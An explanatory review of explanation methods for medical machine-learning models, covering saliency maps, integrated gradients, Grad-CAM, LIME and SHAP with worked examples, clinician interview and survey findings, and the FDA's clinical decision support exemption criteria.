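# Explanation methods in medical machine learning: what clinicians and regulators ask for, and whether saliency maps show how a model decides

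## How explanation methods and saliency maps work

Explanation methods in medical machine learning try to explain why a model produced a particular output. The models learn from data on past patients, such as X-rays labeled with a diagnosis, and then estimate how likely a new patient is to have a disease. For images, developers mostly use deep neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of arithmetic. Such a network can have millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a diagnosis by reading them. Doctors and regulators have asked for explanations, and the most common kind for images is the saliency map, a heatmap over the picture that marks the regions that supposedly mattered for the output.

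Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays, works this way. It checks each film for ten findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, as in pneumonia). According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, it returns a score from 0 to 100 for each finding and a heatmap of where the finding is. Suppose it gives consolidation a score of 87 and shows a red patch over the lower right lung. The patch may mark the pixels that pushed the score up to 87, it may mark where the pneumonia is, or it may just be a useful prompt to look at that part of the film again. Each of these interpretations needs its own evidence.

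Some chest X-ray tools mark where a finding lies without suggesting that the pixels there caused the model's score. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes one such program, hChestXR, which is in routine use at a Turkish emergency department. It draws a coloured box around the suspicious region and adds a confidence score.

### Kinds of explanation

A saliency map is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose computation is simple or structured enough for a person to follow. One example would be a pneumonia score that adds two points for fever and one for a fast heart rate, since the sum is both the prediction and its explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends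 such models, arguing that their explanations match what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that still needs testing. Their example is attention, the weights that some networks assign to parts of their input. Researchers took these weights to be a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that.

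The line between a model's own calculation and a later reconstruction of it is not always sharp. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, the network in the Lunit program has ten channels in its final layer, one for each abnormality. If the heatmap comes straight from those channels, it is part of the model's own calculation. The layers that feed the channels would still be opaque.

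Some explanations concern a single output, and others concern the whole model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced both kinds from the same network. They pictured a whole class of objects by adjusting a blank image until the network gave that class a high score, and they explained the output for a single photograph with a saliency map. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that a feature that matters for one case may matter little overall, and vice versa. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who reads this list learns only about that prediction. To help the doctor judge the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing a varied selection of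 explained cases.

Explanations can take other forms, such as clinical concepts, comparisons with typical cases, or the smallest change to the image that would alter the output. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines these forms. Heatmaps are based on attribution, which assigns each input feature or image region a number meant to measure its contribution to the output. Ketabi and colleagues divide post-hoc attribution methods into those that compute gradients inside the network and those that alter the input and record how the output changes.

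### Methods that use gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. A classifier gives each class a score, and the gradient for a pixel is the rate at which that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues run the image through the network and then use backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, to obtain the gradient for every pixel in one pass. They drop the signs, keep the largest value where a pixel has several colour channels, and draw the result as a map. Their justification is that very close to a given image the network behaves almost like a linear formula,

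$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b,$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I$ is the image as a list of pixel values and $w$ is the list of gradients. In a linear formula the size of a weight is a fair guide to the importance of its pixel.

The gradient measures sensitivity. A large gradient means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. Because the map omits the gradient's sign, a bright spot may count for or against the finding.

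*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, to show that an input can contribute to the output even where the output is not sensitive to it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method attributes none of the output to $x$, although $x$ alone raised it from 0 to 1. A medical classifier could behave the same way on a film with very obvious disease, where more of the same evidence would no longer raise the score.

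Their remedy, integrated gradients, begins with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a completely black one. The method moves from the baseline to the real image $x$ in a straight line, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

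Here $F$ is the network's output. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

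Completeness guarantees what the attributions add up to, but each pixel's share still depends on the baseline. A pixel that already has the baseline's value gets zero attribution, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Air looks dark on a chest film, so with a black baseline the blackest part of a pneumothorax gets an attribution near zero, even if the network relies on it heavily.

Grad-CAM, the saliency method used most often in medical imaging, works on a coarser scale. It grew out of class activation mapping, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) used in *CheXNet*, an early and widely noticed pneumonia classifier. The network's last convolutional layer produces feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In a network with the right layout, the classifier averages each feature map to one number, multiplies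 that number by a weight for the disease, and adds up the results. Class activation mapping applies the same weights to the feature maps before they are averaged, adds the weighted maps together, and enlarges the sum to the size of the X-ray.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks that lack this layout. They take the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and average it over the $Z$ cells. The average serves as the weight of that feature map, and the weighted maps are then summed and passed through ReLU:

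$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy classifier with two feature maps of four cells each makes the arithmetic visible. Say that the first map responds to a hazy patch at the upper left of the film, and the second to a sign of healthy lung at the lower right:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

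The averages are 1 and 0.5. With class weights of 2 and −2, the score for pneumonia is $2 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Each cell makes up a quarter of its average, so the gradient is $2/4 = 0.5$ for every cell of the first map and −0.5 for every cell of the second. These are the Grad-CAM weights, and the combined map is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before ReLU is applied, the map includes all the evidence, and its four cells add up to the score of 1. ReLU then sets the −1 to zero, so the doctor sees one hot spot at the upper left but not the evidence against pneumonia, which had halved the score. The heatmap would look the same if the 2 in the second feature map were 0, which would raise the score to 2, or 6, which would lower it to −1. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual sigmoid function, a score of −1 corresponds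 to a 27 percent probability of pneumonia, compared with 73 percent for a score of 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because, in the everyday photographs they worked with, a negative region often belongs to another object, such as a dog when the map should find the cat. Without ReLU, the error in locating objects rose from about 60 to 75 percent. On a chest film, though, a negative region may be healthy tissue that is evidence against the disease, and a doctor might well want to see it. The formula for class activation maps in the CheXNet paper has no ReLU step. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the toy example, it would highlight only the lower right cell, though software has to draw that map separately.

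Saliency maps are also limited by their resolution. For the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, the map was 14 by 14 cells before enlargement, and it missed the thin frames of bicycles. The enlargement gives the displayed heatmap its smooth outline. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 map would be 2.5 centimetres across, larger than many lung nodules.

Even a sharp map does not show what the network does with the region it marks. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Methods vary in how much their maps differ between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from pixel gradients barely differ, and they designed Grad-CAM to separate the classes. Rudin also objects that papers tend to show heatmaps only for correct labels, so readers cannot tell whether the wrong labels would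 have produced the same picture. All six examples in the CheXNet paper are correct predictions.

### Methods that alter the input

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball", because a ball was also in the picture. The study also showed that a part of the image can produce a strong response inside the network without having the strongest effect on the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

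The size of the grey square affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen an image with a patch missing. Occlusion also fails when evidence is redundant. If a classifier reports pneumonia whenever it detects a shadow in either lung, and the patient has one in both, covering one shadow does not change the score, so occlusion marks neither as important.

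LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many pieces at once. Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They then make many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and run the classifier on each copy. Finally they fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each superpixel, choosing it to make

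$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

as small as possible. In this sum $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for an altered copy, $g(z')$ is the linear model's prediction from the list of superpixels still present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of superpixels keeps the explanation short, and the fitted weights are the attributions.

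LIME's linear model can be wrong if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image being explained. LIME also cannot express anything that the superpixels do not capture. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels every sepia-toned photograph as retro, where no single patch is responsible. A chest X-ray classifier that responded to the film's overall exposure would be hard to explain for the same reason.

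SHAP deals with the redundancy problem by borrowing from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payment. A feature's attribution is the change it makes when it joins a set $S$ of other features, averaged over all the orders in which the full set $F$ could assemble:

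$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\Big)$$

For the patient with a shadow in both lungs, whichever shadow comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives an attribution of one half. The attributions plus the output the model would give without any information about the patient add up to the actual output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property, give absent features zero, and never reduce a feature's attribution when its contribution grows.

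Computing the exact sum is rarely feasible, because ten features already have 1,024 subsets and each further feature doubles the number, so software estimates it from samples. The software also has to estimate what the model would output if a feature were missing. SHAP is meant to average the model's output over the values that the missing feature could plausibly have, given the others. Many versions instead assume that features are independent, so they can combine a small child's age with an 80-year-old's blood pressure and include the model's output for that impossible combination in a real patient's explanation.

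Two well-defined methods can give different results even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baselines. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". A doctor's question about which part of the film was most important therefore has no single answer unless it also specifies how to measure importance.

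### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

Faithfulness is how well an explanation identifies what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Localization is how much a saliency map overlaps with a region that an expert has marked.

In an invented example, a patient has pneumonia at the base of the right lung. A CT scan confirms it, and a radiologist uses the scan to outline the area on the chest film. The classifier correctly reports pneumonia, but it responds only to a marker in the corner of the film, because most of the pneumonia films in its training data came from the one hospital that uses this marker. A saliency map that highlights only the marker is faithful, but it looks absurd to a doctor and misses the outline. A map that highlights thin stripes along the ribs inside the outline has good localization.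 However, a doctor would find it odd, because pneumonia is not a disease of the ribs, and it is not faithful, because the ribs had no effect on the score. A smooth patch over a faint shadow at the base of the left lung could convince a doctor who has only the film, but it is on the wrong side, and the classifier did not use that area either.

The marker in this case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Medical images contain many such features. One of the CheXNet examples shows a patient with a pneumothorax and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A classifier could score well on such X-rays by detecting the tube.

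The three properties do not always occur together in real data either. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI scans. It classified pituitary tumours with about 95 percent accuracy, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7 percent of those images. The network may have relied on something other than the tumour, since earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from the tumour's surroundings and from the choice of slice. Alternatively, Grad-CAM may have highlighted regions the network did not use. Localization scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations. When Akter and colleagues added a training objective that rewards consistent heatmaps, the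 share of images in which the hottest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27 to 36 percent across all tumour types, but three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more faithful.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers must rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Expert opinion cannot replace these proxies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input.

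An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

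In hospitals, this question of benefit arises with clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists recommended orders, safety alerts and reminders about preventive care among its uses. The main worry about its users is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the US Food and Drug Administration considers this bias more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options. A heatmap could reduce the bias if an odd-looking map makes the doctor stop and check, but it could also make the bias worse. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who trusts a model's stated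 reasons, and a doctor who sees a convincing heatmap for a wrong diagnosis is in much the same position.

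## What clinicians ask for in interviews and surveys

Developers built many explanation methods without consulting the doctors and nurses who would use them. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, were among the first to consult clinicians before a hospital had installed a tool. They interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were still in specialist training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a hypothetical case. The intensive-care clinicians heard about a model that warns of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought was at risk of one. The emergency clinicians heard about a patient who seems well but whom a model ranks as high risk.

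All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical features had driven the output, mainly to compare them with their own judgement. One junior clinician said a number without an explanation would count for less in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. The group also asked for a certainty score, the changes in the patient's condition that had led to the alarm, and models that weigh evidence roughly as doctors do. They thought examples of similar patients could help with a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or an emergency, where time is short. They also pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so it is unclear what "similar" should mean.

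The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues when a model had played a part. It would also help them decide whether to return to the bedside, order another test or intervene. They wanted to know where the model was weak, for example if it lacked part of a patient's history. They did not expect perfect accuracy and would accept a weaker model if they understood why it fell short.

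Most of the ten clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, and some took part in research on it, so they were not typical. The questions also suggested some of the answers. For instance, Tonekaboni and colleagues asked whether it would help to see the measurements that had influenced the model most, and whether this could save time, which few people would deny.

### Feature lists, counterfactuals and rules

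Later researchers asked clinicians to compare different types of explanation. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, who worked in fields from general practice to surgery and had 2 to 30 years of experience. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that they followed a list of topics but allowed open answers. Röber and colleagues showed the clinicians a toy example with three explanations. The first was a bar chart of SHAP attributions. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the patient's data that would alter the output. The third was a set of short weighted rules that made up the model itself.

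Most participants preferred the bar chart of feature scores because they could take it in at a glance, though participants admitted that they might also prefer feature scores because they already knew them. The chart's simplicity made some participants suspicious, and one found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Counterfactuals took longer to understand and left open whether a change would help the patient or only alter the model's output. One participant objected that a counterfactual describes some other patient. The rules resembled clinical reasoning and gave a sense of control, but two participants thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

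In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared the same three types of explanation using a real model that estimates a hospital ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres each reviewed five high-risk patient cases, which the researchers had created by altering real records. For each case, they ranked the five features they considered most important, then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each one. They also rated the explanations from −2 to 2.

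Participants agreed most strongly that attribution, which Brown and colleagues computed with integrated gradients, had increased their trust in the model. Their agreement averaged 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attribution also led them to change their rankings most often. At the end, 18 of the 39 participants said they would like to see several types of explanation together, and 30 preferred a short list of top features to a full one. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses' work follows protocols that an explanation is less likely to affect.

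The lead is small, and the attribution display had an advantage because Brown and colleagues added to it any feature that appeared in the other two explanations. It showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the others. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so extra trust in the model did no harm, though it could if the model raised a false alarm.

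Clinicians who like attributions may still find the charts hard to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 qualitative studies in which hospital staff commented on a working tool or a prototype. Staff in four of the studies found SHAP plots or values hard to understand. One said there were "too many dots in the plot", and another said, "I am not a mathematician". They preferred simple charts, groups of related features and whole-number percentages.

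In eight of the 16 studies, staff wanted information they could act on, such as a recommended next step or a list of factors that treatment could change. One participant saw no use in a history of hypertension, because nobody can do anything about it. Attributions and counterfactuals cannot safely meet this request, because they describe the model, not the causes of illness. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving raised the predicted risk, and the counterfactual explanation listed less oxygen as one of the changes that would lower the predicted risk. A nurse who turned down the oxygen because of this explanation could harm the patient.

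### Heatmaps, boxes and written reports

Most of this research concerns measurements in patient records. Ketabi and colleagues asked about images, in a survey of 26 radiologists and 20 residents (radiologists in training) from hospitals in Toronto. The survey had 30 questions and took about 20 minutes.

Many radiologists ask for heatmaps. Among those with more than ten years of experience, 79 percent said that heatmaps of the model's attention help make a model explainable, as did 65 percent of residents. Even more, 86 percent of the experienced radiologists and 70 percent of the residents, wanted the model to focus on relevant features of the image. Both groups also chose written explanations and representative cases. Counterfactuals were the least popular, at 33 percent.

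Seniors and residents differed most on standardized terminology and scoring systems, such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to classify findings in the breast. Of the seniors, 86 percent wanted the model to use them, but none of the residents did. Residents learn the same systems, so they may have understood the option differently. Seniors also worried more about bias in the training data (86 versus 45 percent). Half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias, and the other half were unsure.

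These percentages come from about 14 seniors and 20 residents. Eleven of the 14 seniors favoured heatmaps, which would be compatible with a true share of about 52 to 92 percent even if they had been a random sample. The difference between seniors and residents on heatmaps could easily be chance, but their difference on terminology is unlikely to be.

Ketabi and colleagues did not offer confidence measures as a type of explanation, so their survey does not show how many respondents wanted them. When judging a model's output, however, respondents ranked its confidence second, after its performance and ahead of the quality of its explanations. Fifteen respondents already consult similar cases most of the time, and another 18 do so sometimes. Seventy-eight percent considered it crucial to validate models on outside data, such as data from several hospitals, and 74 percent said the same of prospective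 validation, which follows new patients as they arrive.

The questionnaire described the heatmaps as "indicating model attention", so respondents were asking for maps that show what the model attends to. Overlap with the disease alone would not meet that request. In their guidelines for developers, Ketabi and colleagues themselves call post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM "not highly reliable".

Heatmaps did much worse in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), which asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate example explanations on chest X-rays. The explanations were a heatmap, a bounding box around the suspicious area, a written report, a conversation with a chatbot, and the four combinations of one visual and one text format. Participants also rated a diagnosis without an explanation. The table gives average scores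 for the main formats on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Format | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation at all on every measure except completeness. The box with a report scored highest on every measure, perhaps because it resembles the work of a human colleague. Neither the box nor the report shows what drove the model's output, and both could be right even if the model had relied on a shortcut. They could also be wrong in ways a doctor can spot. In one sample from the paper, the diagnosis is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report describes a small pneumothorax.

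The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. The Toronto respondents all worked in radiology and answered a question about heatmaps in general. Wagner and Schlippe's participants, only 12 percent of whom worked in radiology, rated particular pictures. In their paper's examples, the heatmap and the box appear with different diagnoses, so the choice of film may have influenced the scores.

Van Dort and colleagues summarize a study by Shulha and colleagues in which physicians had mixed views of a heatmap for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The physicians liked being able to switch it on and off, which helped them judge how consistently the tool picked out relevant areas. But they could not tell how the marked areas affected the severity score.

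### Accuracy, certainty and conflicting explanations

Some clinicians care less about the explanation than about whether the model is right. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, two explanation methods listed the three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, only the first method named the vital sign that triggered the alarm. For the other, both methods named it but ranked it differently.

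The conflict did not worry the participants much as long as the prediction was correct. Six indicated they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously and examine the patient even if the explanation was poor. Participants tended to favour whichever explanation matched their own view, and one senior doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth". Such preferences reflect how plausible an explanation seems and cannot settle which list is more faithful to the model.

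All the predictions in these scenarios were correct, so Rahman could not observe how clinicians react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. That is plausible, but none of the participants had used AI decision support, so they were predicting their own behaviour.

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* is an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms. Most of the clinicians interviewed did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One wanted "to know less" because there was already too much to deal with. Others compared the software to their own expertise, which also relies partly on instinct. A few did want explanations, partly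 to learn about an algorithm's weaknesses. But high accuracy does not guarantee that an output is right for a particular patient. If a program reads 95 percent of recordings correctly, the clinician still has to identify the 5 percent it misreads.

Clinicians repeatedly ask for a certainty score. Röber and colleagues heard this request, and six participants in Rahman's study made it too. Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues suggested that a tool could report only outputs with very high certainty, because staff start to ignore alarms that are frequent. A certainty score helps only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the outputs with a certainty of 80 percent are correct.

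About half of the participants in the Dutch interviews also wanted to know which data the developers had used, how large the sample was and how they had validated the model. A third of them said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, as with laboratory equipment. One participant distinguished trust from responsibility, and wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision that was "not your own thought".

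It is unclear how much clinicians want to know about how the data were prepared. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* reviews 16 articles on explainability. Fourteen stress explanations of the output, and only three deal with data preparation. In the Toronto survey, by contrast, transparent data preparation was among the most popular ways to make a model more explainable and trustworthy. Respondents could choose it from a list, which may have prompted them to consider it.

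### Requests by purpose

Clinicians want explanations for several purposes, and a format that suits one may be useless for another. The table sorts their requests by three of these purposes. Researchers rarely asked about each purpose separately, so some entries are interpretations. A dash means the studies offer no clear example.

| Type of explanation | Checking one output | Justifying a decision to a colleague | Learning when the model fails |
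|---|---|---|---|
| List of important features | Compare the model's reasons with one's own (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | Name the variables behind the output (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | Give developers feedback on the causes of false alarms (Tonekaboni and colleagues) |
| Heatmap or bounding box | See which area matters (Ketabi and colleagues; Wagner and Schlippe) | – | See how consistently a tool marks relevant areas (Van Dort and colleagues) |
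| Written report or standard terminology | Read the findings in a familiar form (Wagner and Schlippe) | Use terms that colleagues share (Ketabi and colleagues) | – |
| Similar cases | Compare the patient with earlier ones (Van Dort and colleagues) | – | – |
| Counterfactual | See how a changed value would alter the output (Röber and colleagues) | – | – |
| Rules or another transparent model | Trace how the model reached the output (Röber and colleagues) | Have something concrete to base a decision on (Röber and colleagues) | Find out why the model departs from the clinical protocol (Tonekaboni and colleagues) |
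| Certainty score | Decide how much weight to give the output (Röber and colleagues) | – | Hold back uncertain outputs (Tonekaboni and colleagues) |
| Training data and validation | – | – | Know which patients the data represent (Röber and colleagues) |

The most common purpose of an explanation is to check an output, which Van Dort and colleagues found in nine of their 16 studies. Clinicians often do this by checking whether the explanation agrees with what they already know. A participant in one of those studies said that if an algorithm kept pointing to an unfamiliar biomarker, it would be hard to tell whether the system was producing nonsense or had found something doctors had missed. This kind of check can catch an absurd explanation, but it can also lead a doctor to reject a correct output because its explanation is unfamiliar, or to accept a wrong output because its explanation is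 familiar.

To justify a decision, doctors need reasons their colleagues recognize. In the Toronto survey, 44 of the 46 respondents said they explain their own diagnoses by pointing to important features of the image, which may be why so many want models to do the same. But if a model's explanation is not faithful, the doctor passes on a reason that had nothing to do with the model's output.

A single heatmap may reveal one odd result, but a doctor needs many cases with known outcomes to learn which patients the model tends to get wrong. Clinicians seem to know this, since the ten whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed said they would keep using a tool if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

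### From stated wishes to better care

Interviews with 10, 11 or 14 people are useful for learning what clinicians might want, but not how many of them want it. People interested in AI are also more likely to agree to an interview, as Röber and colleagues acknowledge. Larger surveys tend to ask broader questions. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a national survey of 941 academic physicians, 144 of the 795 who answered the relevant question had not adopted AI. Of these 144, 58 percent cited an insufficient understanding of AI and 56 percent distrusted its accuracy. Training might help with the lack of understanding as much as an explanation of each output would.

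Most respondents in the surveys about images had little experience with the technology. Among the Toronto respondents, 52 percent had no significant experience with machine learning and another 26 percent knew only the basic concepts. Among Wagner and Schlippe's participants, 63 percent said they had no experience with AI-based diagnosis. Respondents like these can say what information they want, but they may not know whether a given method can supply it. For example, a radiologist who asks for a map of the model's attention may reasonably assume that any heatmap shows it.

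Clinicians' stated wishes can also conflict. In the Toronto survey, 42 of the 46 respondents called explainability a prerequisite for trust, yet most of them also said that a model without explanations could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. It is easy to call explanations necessary in a survey, and respondents may answer differently when they have to weigh explanations against performance.

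Clinicians' preferences also don't establish what improves care. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88 percent of participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately made half of the diagnoses wrong, and 50 percent of participants trusted false diagnoses across the formats. Even with the box and report, their favourite format, 32 percent of participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20 percent partly wrong.

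## What United States regulators ask for

Two American agencies have set out what clinicians should be able to learn about medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include some software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Both have concentrated on background information that some clinicians also ask for, such as details of the patients in a tool's training data and the results of its validation. Neither agency calls for a saliency map in its rules on decision support.

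### The exemption for decision support

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January that replaced a version from earlier the same month. Software is exempt only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

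1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
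4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so to avoid relying primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Software that advises patients or their families is a device, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals.

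Whether a measurement counts as a signal or as medical information depends partly on how often it is taken, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern, though hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen do in one of the guidance's examples.

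The guidance is not binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and developers may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

### What a clinician must be able to review

Of the four criteria, independent review comes closest to a demand for explanations. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
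- the input data, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need
- a plain-language summary of the method, which might be a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning
- a description of the data behind the method, so that the clinician can judge whether they represent the patients at hand
- the results of the clinical studies that validated the software, including any groups of patients in which it is untested or performs unevenly
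- relevant facts about the individual patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

Developers should supply adequate background even if the software is complex or proprietary. They should also start with the information that matters most for the decision, since too much detail can overload a clinician. Some may need usability tests to find out whether their presentation works.

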